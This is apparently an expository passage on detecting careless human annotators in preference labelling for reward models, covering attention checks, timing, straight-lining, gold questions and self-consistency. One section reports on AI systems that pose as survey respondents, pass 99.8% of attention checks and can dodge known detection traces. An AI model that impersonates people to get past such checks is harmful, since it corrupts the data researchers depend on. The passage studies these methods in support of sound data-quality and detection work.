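If developers could tell which labels were careless, they could remove them before training a reward model. Survey researchers have several tools for spotting careless respondents, which Berinsky, Frydman and colleagues (2024) divide into direct and indirect measures in *Measuring Attentiveness in Self-Administered Surveys*. Direct measures are attention checks, meaning questions or instructions whose correct response shows that the person was reading. Indirect measures look for signs of carelessness in ordinary answers, such as speed. Most of these tools assume a plain questionnaire, and a playful design can hide carelessness or make careful people look careless.

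### Instructions hidden in a question

Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) introduced one of the best-known attention checks in *Instructional manipulation checks*. It looks like an ordinary question with a long introduction. In their example, the question seems to ask which sports people play, but the introduction tells them to ignore the list and click on the screen's title. Anyone who ticks a sport probably hasn't read the introduction.

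Among students with no particular interest in psychology, 28.7% failed an attention check given on paper, compared with 17.5% of students considering a degree in the subject and 14.0% of uninterested students who had a supervisor in the room. An easier version showed a rating scale with no question, along with the instruction "Please click on the little blue circle at the bottom of the screen". About 7% of more than 1,000 undergraduates clicked on the scale instead.

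To test whether people who failed the check also missed other details, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 213 New York University students to imagine wanting a cold soda on a hot beach. Some read that the soda would come from a fancy resort, others that it would come from a run-down grocery store. People usually offer more for the resort's soda, but the students as a whole did not. The 54% who passed the check followed the usual pattern, offering $3.04 at the resort and $2.05 at the store. Those who failed offered $2.43 and $3.05, but their offers varied too much for this difference to mean much. The results suggest that those who failed had overlooked the two or three words that differed between the versions, although the contrast between the two groups could have been due to chance.

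This kind of check catches people who skip instructions, which matters if annotators have to apply a company's written rules. It can also fail someone who skips a dull paragraph but reads both chatbot answers closely. Oppenheimer and colleagues warn that the check works less well the more it differs from the other questions.

It is hard to make an attention check look like part of a game. A dense paragraph between two cartoon scenes stands out, so even a careless player may stop to read it. A short instruction such as "tap the blue star" would fit better, but players expect to follow on-screen commands, and a player who follows this one may still not read two long answers about tax.

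### Short instructions and impossible claims

An instructed-response item is a plain command placed among ordinary questions, such as "please select 'Slightly disagree' below". It takes seconds to answer and is hard to misunderstand. But someone clicking at random on a seven-point scale will pass one time in seven. If the command is to click the left of two chatbot answers, a random clicker will pass half the time, and it would take five such commands to reduce the chance of passing them all to about 3%.

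A bogus item is a question or statement about something that can't be true. Wimmer, Biegler and colleagues give the example "I was born on February 30th" in *SQT*, and other researchers ask whether people have eaten at a fictional restaurant. These items catch people who say yes to everything but not those who say no to everything. They also work badly in a game with a story, because a player who has just talked to a penguin may take February 30th as a joke and play along, or answer as her character.

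Martherus (2023), of the polling company Morning Consult, compared 12 checks in a survey of 10,000 American adults. The table shows the failure rates for eight types.

| Type of check | How people failed | Share who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Command in a separate question | Didn't pick the required options | Over 50% |
| Grid item with one reasonable answer | Gave a different answer | 28% |
| Straight-lining | Gave the same rating for over 90% of a grid | 12% |
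| Command inside a grid | Didn't pick the required option | 10% |
| Word association | Didn't match a word such as "book" with "pen" | 6% |
| Arithmetic, multiple choice | Picked a wrong answer | 5% |
| Arithmetic, typed | Typed a wrong answer | 3% |
| Same question asked twice | Gave inconsistent answers | 1% |

So many people failed the first check partly because it was confusing. The instructions were to select one item, then to ignore that and select two particular ones, and many people chose only one of the two. A high failure rate can therefore result from a badly designed check rather than careless participants.

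To compare attention checks, Martherus included an experiment in which people's choice between two disease programmes depends on whether the description counts lives saved or deaths. Someone who doesn't read the description can't be influenced by its wording. A good check should therefore separate people who respond to the wording from people who don't, and the command inside a grid did this best.

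A seriousness question asks people whether they were careful. Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?*, quote one in which researchers promise full payment whatever the answer, then ask whether they should include the person's data. This can identify people who know they were careless and are willing to admit it. But in the soda study, people who failed the hidden instruction rated their own motivation at 5.5 out of 9, compared with 5.6 for those who passed. People who have just enjoyed a game may be even less inclined to say that researchers should exclude their answers.

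Lundmark and colleagues studied 66 data collections from psychology experiments, with 194,433 respondents. They tested whether each experiment's effect was stronger among people who passed its attention check, as it should be if the check picks out careful readers. The effect was clearly stronger among people who passed checks that gave a plain command, but not among those who passed seriousness questions or followed instructions hidden in a long paragraph. Questions about the experiment itself, such as which of two scenarios the person had read, worked best. This comparison is rough, because different checks may have accompanied different experiments.

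A question about the content of the answers could be a useful check on preference labels. For example, after an annotator chooses between two answers about sleep, the screen could ask which one mentioned caffeine. This would test whether she had read the relevant text without requiring her to prefer either answer.

Even this check could fail in a game with the wrong scoring rule. If players earned a point for each comparison but lost all their points when they failed a check, they would have a strong reason to scan for commands and memorable details but no reason to think about which answer is better. An alert player could then pass every check while choosing answers at random.

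### Completion times

A completion-time cut-off removes people who finish too quickly to have read the questions. It needs no extra questions, and respondents may not notice it. Wimmer and colleagues built a tool that calculates a speeding index for each person:

Speeding index = person's time / median time

Anyone slower than the median gets a score of 1, and researchers choose the cutoff below which someone counts as speeding. If the cutoff is 0.5 and the median time for a survey is 300 seconds, someone who finishes in 120 seconds scores 0.4 (120/300) and is excluded.

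Now suppose a game version adds 240 seconds of animation that nobody can skip. The same person takes 360 seconds and the median rises to 540, so her index becomes 0.67 and she passes without having read any more carefully. A countdown timer can also let her pass, by making everyone else rush. If it cuts the median to 150 seconds and she still takes 120, her index is 0.8.

Timing each vote only from the moment both answers appear until the click solves the first problem. The second calls for a fixed minimum time based on the length of the text. For example, a voter can't fully read two 500-word answers in 20 seconds, though they may have spotted a disqualifying mistake in the first line.

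People who answer slowly aren't necessarily being careful, since they may be checking their messages. In the soda study, people who failed the check took 153 seconds on average and those who passed took 191, but whether someone had passed accounted for only 17% of the variation in times. In Dejonckheere's experiment with virtual coins, the lower consistency also didn't show up in completion times. In a review of the research, *Attention checks and how to use them*, Muszyński (2023) recommends combining checks with the time spent on each question. Times for each question would reveal someone who read the first pair of answers for three minutes and then clicked through the next twenty.

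### Runs of identical answers

Straight-lining is easy to measure in a grid where every question has the same scale. Suppose four people rate six statements about a chatbot's answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Person | Clear | Accurate | Confusing | Useful | Friendly | Too long | Longest run | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
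| Ben | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Cleo | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Dan | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.14 |

The longest run is the largest number of identical ratings in a row. The variance measures how far a person's ratings spread around their average. Ben's ratings average 3.5, and their distances from it are 0.5, 0.5, −1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The squares of these distances add up to 7.5, and dividing by the six ratings gives a variance of 1.25.

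Both measures catch Ana, who rated the answer as both clear and confusing. If all six statements had been compliments, her ratings could have been sincere. Dan is almost certainly doing much the same thing, but he gave the same rating to only 83% of the statements, so Martherus's 90% rule would miss him. Cleo's zigzag passes both tests with the best scores in the table, even though she rated the answer as accurate but neither clear nor friendly, which looks more like a pattern than an opinion. Checking for low variance can't detect people who vary their ratings at random.

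Wimmer and colleagues' tool checks for straight-lining, or runs of identical answers, only among questions with identical scales on the same page. Many games show one question per screen, often with a different answer format each time, so the tool may have nothing to check. A company that switches to a game might then see straight-lining disappear from its reports and mistake this for better data.

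The measure can also raise false alarms. A sample screen from the tool shows a gamified sports survey that 29 people started and 20 finished. The tool flagged nobody for speeding and 20 people for straight-lining. A warning that applies to everyone who completes a survey can't help researchers decide whom to remove, and the cut-off was probably too strict for that design.

When people compare pairs of answers, the closest equivalent is a long run of clicks on the same side. If the answers are placed on random sides, a careful person labelling 100 pairs has about a 4% chance of clicking left ten times in a row at some point, so a project should look for longer runs. Someone who always picks the longer answer won't produce unusual runs, because the longer answer keeps changing sides.

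### Whether to remove people who fail

Researchers don't agree on what to do with the results of these tests, and many never run any. Of 3,298 psychology journal articles from 2022 that were based on online questionnaires, 55% reported no evaluation of data quality and another 24% used only one method, according to *Practices in Data-Quality Evaluation*.

Data from Lundmark and colleagues give only modest support to the usual argument for removing people who fail attention checks, which is that careless answers are noise. Removing the 40% of respondents who failed raised the average effect from 0.05 to 0.06, and 57 of the 66 effects were statistically significant both before and after. The people who failed weren't answering blindly, since 22 of the effects were significant in the expected direction among them alone.

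Removing 40% of respondents also increases the uncertainty in an average by about 29% if the remaining answers are just as varied. Even with a 20% larger effect, researchers would be slightly less able to detect it than if they had kept everyone.

Those experiments compared two groups, though, and carelessness that affects both groups equally will largely cancel out. Preference labels are more like an opinion poll, which measures how many people choose each option. In *Beyond Leprechauns*, by Aaron Moss of the survey company CloudResearch, 38% to 61% of people who failed checks reported scuba diving, compared with 3% to 5% of reliable respondents. Suppose the true figure is 4%, but one respondent in ten is careless and half of those say yes. The survey result will be 8.6%, more than double the true figure. The case for removing careless respondents is therefore stronger when their answers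 lean one way.

Removing people who fail attention checks can also skew the sample. Oppenheimer and colleagues found no differences in age or gender between students who passed and students who failed. But SurveyEngine's *The science of attention checks* cites research by Anduiza and Galais (2016) in which people who failed tended to be younger, less educated and less interested in the topic. That research also suggested that researchers might do better without hidden instructions. If half of a sample is young and 40% of the young people fail, compared with 20% of the others, only 43% of those who remain will be young. Researchers can give the remaining young people extra weight, but these people may be unusually patient or interested. A chatbot trained on their preferences could suit people who enjoy reading long answers.

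A single check is also a poor way to identify careless people. *Within-Subjects Attention Check Study* reports an experiment in which 543 American students each took five checks, four of them from *The Use and Usefulness of Attention Checks in Behavioral Research* (Perfecto and O'Donnell, 2025). Ninety-four students failed a hidden instruction. A riddle-like question said that a trophy won't go into a suitcase "because it's too small" and asked what was too small, and 106 students failed to answer that it was the suitcase. Only 15 students failed both checks, and about 18 would have if the two kinds of failure were unrelated. A project that used one of these checks would therefore have removed mostly different people from a project that used the other.

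Careful annotators also fail attention checks sometimes. Suppose a careful annotator fails any given check 5% of the time, a careless one fails it half the time, and each failure is independent of the others. With one check, a project would remove 5% of careful annotators and 50% of careless ones. If it used four checks and removed people who failed at least two, it would remove only 1.4% of the careful annotators and 69% of the careless ones.

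Muszyński recommends more than one check, especially in long surveys, and prefers checks that are hard to recognise over long hidden instructions. Martherus found that some checks reveal much more than others, so he weighted them. When he only counted how many of his five best checks people passed, those who passed all five were the only group to respond to the disease wording as strongly as expected from earlier studies. When he used weights, the top three-fifths of respondents responded that strongly, so he could keep many more people.

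Experienced workers may learn to recognise the common checks, because researchers often copy them from published papers and people who take surveys every day see the same ones many times. Checks that are harder to recognise reduce this problem, but some attentive people fail them, as happened in Martherus's survey. Its trick questions, such as asking about a fake product, had failure rates of 11% to 49%.

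Attention checks can also change how people answer the questions that follow. SurveyEngine describes research by Hauser and Schwarz in which a check made people think more systematically about later questions. By contrast, Kung and colleagues (2018) found no effect on ordinary rating scales in two studies with 816 people. Comparing two chatbot answers takes more reasoning than rating a mood, so a check might well make annotators more careful. But some annotators may resent being suspected of carelessness, and SurveyEngine notes that some people fail checks on purpose.

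A check can also be used to make people more careful. In a second experiment, Oppenheimer and colleagues put the hidden instruction first and made people repeat the check until they passed. Fifty of the 144 students failed at first, and 35 of those passed on the second try. Afterwards, the students who had initially failed offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, much like everyone else. This approach kept everyone in the sample, and the results suggest that most of them could do the task once they read it.

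It might not work as well for labelling, which can go on for hours after the check. In five studies of repeated choices, *Attention! Do We Really Need Attention Checks?* reports that people who failed a check behaved differently from those who passed, starting with the first trial. So fatigue isn't the only reason for careless answers. A check at the start could help, but a project would probably need reminders later. Another option, which SurveyEngine attributes to 2014 work by Adam Berinsky and others, is to keep every label and report the results separately for each level of attention. If careful and careless annotators prefer the same answers, the developer doesn't need to remove anyone. If they don't, the developer knows how much the result depends on the cut-off.

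Pew Research Center ran a larger test of ways to remove bogus respondents in a November 2024 survey of 11,114 American adults. It tried attention checks, an automated service that screens people before they start, and matching respondents to voter records, according to the news report *Pew finds no simple way to remove bogus respondents from online polls* (2026). Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, concluded that no single method reliably solved the problem.

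### Survey answers from AI

All of these checks assume that a correct response comes from an attentive person. In November 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood published evidence in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that this assumption is no longer safe. He built an AI system that answers surveys as an invented person. According to CloudResearch, it passed 99.8% of attention checks in 6,000 trials and made no mistakes on logic puzzles.

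AI systems now pass attention checks so reliably that using these checks can make a sample worse. Suppose 5 of 100 respondents are AI systems that always pass, and 40% of the 95 humans fail. Removing everyone who fails raises the AI share of the sample from 5% to 8%.

AI systems don't answer as people do. In the Pew study *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that AI-generated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. Labels from such respondents could teach a reward model that, for example, older people all want the same kind of answer.

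Westwood showed that AI can pass the checks, but not how often it takes real surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that he and others fail to distinguish three things: people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, AI systems that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and AI systems that join a survey panel and take part on their own. The third is much harder because companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch follow each account over time, verify devices, and look for suspicious patterns across many surveys, so an AI system would have to do more than pass the checks in one questionnaire. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

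Estimates of how common the problem is vary widely. A 2026 study funded by Prolific used Prolific's own detection tool and flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The tool flagged about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth company, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were mostly poor, while chatbots that the researchers tested on the same survey outperformed humans on nearly every measure. The researchers therefore suspect that the flagged answers came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

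In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. The trial used four well-known chatbots and an AI system that Prolific had built. These may be easier to catch than a system designed to escape detection. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool and that Prolific has a financial interest in the result.

Another 2026 study, by Zhang and colleagues, produced higher figures. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that people the researchers had verified as human failed the study's AI-detection tests about 2% of the time. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. If AI always fails and ordinary users fail as often as the verified humans, about 4% of the Prolific responses came from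 AI. The true share could be lower, since ordinary users may be less careful than people who know researchers have verified them.

Many more people may be using AI for part of a survey. In a pilot for *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some no doubt had innocent reasons, but some of the answers were obviously AI-generated. For the main study, the researchers added tests meant to block bots. One asked people to confirm they were human and stopped only 0.2%. Such a test doesn't prevent a real person from using a chatbot in another tab.

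Detection has shifted from people's answers to their behaviour. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends recording keystrokes, asking people directly about AI use, and including attention checks that need a written answer. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that AI-text detectors easily caught simple uses of AI, but did little better than chance when an AI system played a consistent person throughout. Such systems still left behavioural traces, and combining several traces improved detection by 0.14 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, someone who knew about a particular trace could avoid leaving it.

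These methods are harder to use on preference labels, particularly in games. A click on one of two answers leaves no text to examine. Players also swipe, drag and tap in ways that people filling in a form don't, so a company would need new examples of normal human behaviour for each game. A survey panel can also follow an account for years, which is impossible on a voting site that doesn't require accounts, such as compar:IA.

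## Checking judgements that have no right answer

An attention check can show that an annotator read an instruction, but her preference between two chatbot answers has no correct value to check it against. Comparing her with other annotators is a poor substitute when preferences are close. Suppose 60% of careful people prefer a detailed answer about sleep and 40% prefer a short one. Two careful people chosen at random will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50% expected if they chose by coin toss. Disagreement over such a pair is therefore almost no evidence of carelessness.

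Developers have dealt with this in opposite ways. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a dataset of about 40,000 human comparisons, removed outlying labels and pairs that annotators disagreed about strongly. Agreement among the remaining labels is high (0.89, where 1 is perfect), but removing disagreements raises that figure whether or not they were mistakes. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers banned a few very poor annotators but otherwise did not filter people "based on agreement or other direct measures of label quality", as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts. They hoped that a larger, more varied dataset would be worth as much as a smaller one with more checking.

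A project can avoid this choice if it can measure care without relying on agreement between people.

### Gold questions that look like the rest

Gold questions can work for preferences if nearly all careful people would choose the same answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, add that these questions should look like ordinary ones, so that annotators can't save their effort for the gold questions.

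They find candidates with an existing reward model. It scores both answers, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability p that people prefer the first. Then:

Certainty = 2 × |p − 1/2|

A pair with p at 0.5 has a certainty of 0, and one with p at 0.99 has a certainty of 0.98. The most certain pairs become candidates, which experts can review. On most of the six datasets Liu and colleagues tried, the reward model matched the recorded preference for over 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth.

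They tested the method on 90 people from Prolific, who chose the safer of two chatbot answers to each of nine prompts. Two of the nine were gold questions, and people earned £1 plus a 50p bonus if they got both right. Half saw gold questions chosen by the reward model. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which answer to select.

| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven, if both gold answers were right | Accuracy on the other seven, if not | Gap |
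|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking gold questions reveal behaviour better than instructions do, which is plausible, but their evidence is weak. With seven ordinary questions, a single mistake lowers someone's accuracy by 14 points, and each version had only 45 people, so chance could easily explain a four-point difference between the gaps. The added instruction could also contradict the task. In one case, people were told to select an answer explaining how to hurt an ex-partner on social media when their task was to pick the safer answer, so some of those who failed may have been following the main instruction.

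The other seven pairs had fairly clear answers too. The experiment therefore shows that people who judge some clear pairs correctly tend to judge others correctly. It can't show whether their choices between two reasonable answers reflect what they prefer.

Choosing gold questions with a reward model also carries a risk. If the model has learned to favour length, its most confident predictions will be for pairs in which the longer answer wins, and an annotator who always clicks the longer answer will pass. The experts reviewing the candidates should make sure that the right answer is the shorter one about half the time. Liu and colleagues suggest using a few dozen to a hundred gold questions, because annotators can work together to identify a small set.

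### Asking the same person twice

For closer pairs, a company could ask an expert to review some of each annotator's labels. *How Humans Help LLMs*, by largely the same team, estimates that on three of four preference datasets, the expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator to tell reliably whether someone is always careful or sometimes guesses. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the reviewer knows what share of careful people prefer each answer. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert might have to recheck several hundred of them, and the company might as well pay the expert to do the labelling.

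In the sleep example, a careful annotator and a careful expert agree 52% of the time, while an annotator who tosses a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time. On a pair where 95% of careful people prefer the same answer, those rates are 90.5% and 50%. Expert review therefore works best on pairs that could have served as gold questions.

In self-consistency monitoring, the project shows an annotator some pairs of answers twice and counts how often she chooses the same one. Unusual tastes don't count against her if she applies them consistently.

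The simplest version of the mathematics assumes that she has fixed preferences, judges each pair carefully with probability c, and otherwise tosses a coin. She is careful on both passes with probability c², and then her answers always match. In every other case at least one answer is a coin toss, so they match half the time:

Agreement = c² + (1 − c²)/2 = (1 + c²)/2

If c is 0.8, she is careful both times on 64% of pairs. Half of the remaining 36% match by luck, which brings her agreement to 82%. Luck also makes the measurement imprecise:

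| Care (c) | Expected agreement | Typical error with 50 repeats | Typical error with 200 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 82% | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 6.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 0 | 50% | 7.1 points | 3.5 points |

An annotator who matches herself on 41 of 50 pairs could plausibly have a c between about 0.65 and 0.92. That range is narrow enough to distinguish her from someone who guesses every time, but too wide to rank her against a similar colleague. Repeating 50 pairs would add 5% to a weekly batch of 1,000.

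The result also depends on whether she is careless about the same pairs both times. The formula above assumes that her care varies independently on each pass, as it might if she gets tired. *How Humans Help LLMs* assumes that she is either careful with a pair on both passes or careless on both, as she might be if she always skims long answers about tax. With fixed preferences, agreement is then (1 + c)/2, so a score of 82% means c is 0.64 instead of 0.8. Real annotators probably do some of each, so neither figure should be taken as precise.

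Unsettled preferences cause a bigger problem. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found 68% agreement after three days. The first formula would translate that into a c of just 0.6, although many participants may have read carefully and had no firm preference. The researchers then tested their models only on pairs where people had called one answer "much better", which gave them cleaner labels but left out the close calls.

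*How Humans Help LLMs* allows for such changes of mind and calculates that checking self-consistency still usually requires fewer pairs than expert review, especially when most pairs are closely matched. Before setting a pass mark, a project would need to estimate how often careful people change their minds, because a mark that is fair for easy pairs could fail people who are honestly undecided about hard ones.

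The repeats also have to be far enough apart. Dejonckheere and colleagues could repeat a question about mood within a few minutes, but an annotator may remember two distinctive answers about insomnia and click the same one again. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) avoided this by giving the original pair and a version with the answers reversed to different people. It found high rates of inconsistency on complex answers, but some of that may be disagreement between two careful people. It also estimated that having human experts complete its full set of consistency checks would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days. Most projects could afford to repeat only a random sample.

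### Catching a consistent shortcut

An annotator who always picks the longer answer will match herself on every repeated pair. By the formula, her c is 1, which would make her the best annotator on the project. The table shows how four kinds of annotator would do on different checks, assuming that nobody changes her mind.

| Annotator | Same choice when the pair returns | Same choice when the sides are swapped | Correct on gold questions where the shorter answer is right |
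|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks left | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always clicks the longer answer | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Swapping the sides costs nothing extra if the project is already repeating pairs. It does complicate the scoring when people can call a tie. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), a study of AI models that judge summaries, counts four outcomes separately. Here they are for an imaginary annotator who sees 50 pairs in both orders:

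| Outcome | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer wins both times | 32 | 64% |
| A tie both times | 6 | 12% |
| A tie once and a winner once | 7 | 14% |
| The same side wins both times, so the choice reverses | 5 | 10% |

Her overall consistency, calculated from the top two rows, is 76%. That figure could be misleading on its own, because someone who clicked "tie" every time would score 100% without ever choosing a winner.

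In the study, four AI judges that had to pick a winner reversed their choices on between 24% and 53% of pairs. Choosing at random would produce reversals on about half, so the worst judge was no more consistent than chance. It also matters which side the reversals favour, because random choices favour left and right about equally, while a habit of clicking left makes nearly all the reversals favour the left.

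People did better in *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of AI models in several languages. The researchers repeated 10% of the comparisons with the sides swapped, and human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. This is good evidence that people didn't have a strong habit of clicking one side, but the verdicts would also have stayed the same if everyone had picked the longer answer.

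In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, and some pairs contained the same answer twice as a check. Annotators gave these identical pairs the top similarity score in 46 of 48 cases. A project that collects preferences could also include identical pairs, with "tie" as the right response, although a person who calls everything a tie would pass.

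Checks for position bias need to look at each annotator separately. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the average preference is almost exactly in the middle of the scale, which suggests little bias towards either side. But the average would also be in the middle if half the annotators always clicked left and the other half always clicked right.

Rewording a question can catch annotators who don't read it. A project might ask which of two answers is better and, days later, which one it should delete. Someone who clicks the longer answer out of habit will pick the same answer for both questions. Projects can also reword the material that people judge. In a small follow-up survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores after minor wording changes. Someone other than the annotators should confirm that the two versions mean the same thing, because a small change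 in wording can justify a different answer.

Detecting a preference for length requires gold questions in which the right answer is sometimes the longer one and sometimes the shorter one. An annotator who judges carefully 60% of the time and otherwise picks the longer answer would get every question right when the right answer is longer, but only 60% right when it is shorter. With equal numbers of each, she would score a respectable 80% overall, but the 40-point gap would show how often she uses the shortcut. With 25 questions of each kind, the typical error in that gap is about 10 points, so a shortcut used this often would be hard to miss.

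The project can compare her consistency on pairs of answers that differ greatly in length with her consistency on pairs of nearly equal length. If her consistency falls from 98% to 60%, she was probably making many of her choices by length. Pairs matched for length may also be harder to judge, so the project should check whether other annotators' consistency falls by as much on the same pairs. It could also show her an answer beside a padded copy that repeats the same points. A steady preference for the padded copy would be hard to explain as a liking for detail.

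The same approach works for headings, a confident tone or agreement with the user, but each shortcut needs its own test, so a project can only test for those someone has thought of.

None of these tests would catch a careful annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "kind" and applies that standard every time, but asking for reasons might. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a large multilingual preference dataset, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices in writing. The researchers audited the explanations and removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones, pasted the same text or seemed to be using AI. In total, the project removed more than 350 people who had failed several checks. An explanation can show that an annotator read both answers, even if nobody else shares her preference.

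### Estimating care from ordinary votes

A company can't easily give gold questions or repeated pairs to people who are using its chatbot for their own purposes. Cai and Li suggest a way to estimate their care from ordinary votes. The company takes the two answers from different models, one of which is known to be better overall. Users who read both answers should prefer the stronger model more often than users who click at random:

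Share of votes for the stronger model = 1/2 + care × (m − 1/2)

Here m is the share of votes that the stronger model would get if everyone were careful. Suppose m is 80% and a user votes for the stronger model 34 times out of 50, or 68% of the time. Her rate is 18 points above the 50% expected by chance, and a fully careful user's would be 30 points above it, so her estimated care is 18/30, or 0.6.

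With fifty votes, that estimate has a typical error of about 0.22, so her true care could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 1. A bigger gap between the models would reduce the error, to about 0.12 if careful users preferred the stronger model 98% of the time. If the models were equally good, we couldn't estimate her care from her votes, because careful and careless users would both split their votes evenly.

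Votes alone also can't separate how careful users are from how far apart the models are in quality. If 60% of all votes go to the stronger model, the models may be close and every user careful, or the stronger model may always give the better answer and users may be careful only a fifth of the time. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs to settle this. Their method then estimates how care varies across all users, uses that to refine the estimate for each person, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

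They tested the method on 400 simulated users, who cast 50 votes each. A reward model determined the careful votes, and coin flips determined the rest. They then trained some chatbots on all the votes and others only on votes from the 80% of users who seemed most careful. Filtering raised the trained chatbot's win rate against the original by 1 to 6 percentage points across four main tests. With two equally good models, filtering left the win rate at 59%, although removing the users who really were careless would have raised it to 67%.

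Real users would be harder to sort than the simulated ones, who all shared the reward model's taste. A real user might sincerely prefer the weaker model's short answers and so look careless. If the stronger model writes longer answers, someone who always picks the longer one will look attentive. The method also assumes that each user's care stays constant and that users ask similar kinds of questions. A programmer could read every word and still split her votes evenly if the two models are equally good at code. Cai and Li recognise both assumptions and suggest estimating care separately for different kinds of prompts, which would leave fewer votes for each estimate.

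A related method already has trouble judging people from a small number of votes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8 for most annotators and below 0.4 for a few. The lowest scores came mainly from people who had labelled few examples, so they reflected missing data more than carelessness. A company that removed everyone whose record didn't show they were reliable would mostly remove occasional users, and its chatbot would learn the preferences of its heaviest users.

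### Testing the interface itself

All of these methods check people, so they can miss a problem caused by the interface, such as a countdown timer that makes everyone hurry. To test for this, a project could randomly assign people to a plain or a game-like version of the task, with the same pairs of answers in both. It should compare which answers people choose as well as how many labels they produce.

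An overall comparison of choices could miss a large effect. If the game pushed people towards answer A on half the pairs and towards answer B on the rest, the average might not change. The project team should decide in advance which choices to count, such as how often people pick the longer answer, the more agreeable one or the one on the left. It should also include gold questions and repeated pairs, to see whether any change in choices comes with a change in how carefully people judge.

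Small shifts take a lot of data to detect. With the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, the number of independent judgements needed in each version is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share in the plain version and d is the shift. If people using the plain version pick the longer answer 50% of the time, detecting a rise to 53% takes about 4,360 judgements per version. Detecting a one-point shift would take about 39,000. Even a three-point shift could matter, because training can exploit a small, steady advantage for length.

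Those judgements have to be independent, and labels from one person aren't. Someone who likes long answers brings that preference to every pair, so her fiftieth label adds much less information than a first label from somebody new. The usual correction multiplies the number of labels by:

1 + (labels per person − 1) × correlation

The correlation is 0 if one of a person's labels doesn't help predict her others, and 1 if it predicts them completely. With 50 labels each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. The project then needs about 15,000 labels from 300 people in each version, rather than the 87 people suggested by dividing 4,360 by 50. At that correlation, one person's labels never give more information than 20 independent ones, however long she plays. Researchers who counted every label as independent could mistake the tastes of a few keen players for an effect of the game.

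Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that labels from different people can also be related if those people share working conditions. If everyone uses the game on a Friday and the plain version on a Monday, any difference between the labels may be due to the day of the week. Running both versions at once avoids this. Projects should also record who gave each label, in which version and after how long at work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the preference datasets available to researchers usually lack information about workload and breaks, and don't reliably identify raters.

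*LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, shows how to isolate one feature. People compared the same ad placements with and without an ad label. The researchers kept the interface the same and randomised the order of the answers, so they could attribute differences to the label more confidently than if they had redesigned the whole screen. A test of game elements could similarly add only the leaderboard or only the timer.

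The researchers also split their data randomly in half and found very similar overall preferences in each half, with reliability of 0.975 and 0.966 in the two conditions. This shows they had enough data for a stable result, but it can't rule out a shared bias. If everyone favoured longer answers, both halves of the data would show that preference.

### Paying for measured care

A company that can measure annotators' care can also pay them for it. Suppose it repeats 50 pairs and offers an annotator either £10 for matching her earlier choice on at least 41 of them, or 20p for every match. An annotator with a c of 0.8 matches on 41 on average. With the first bonus, she has about a 59% chance of earning £10 and otherwise earns nothing. With the second, she earns £8.20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 54p.

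The proportional bonus depends less on luck, and each extra match earns the rater the same amount. With the all-or-nothing bonus, raters near the pass mark can lose the whole bonus through a couple of unlucky mismatches, and raters who dislike risk will want higher pay to accept that.

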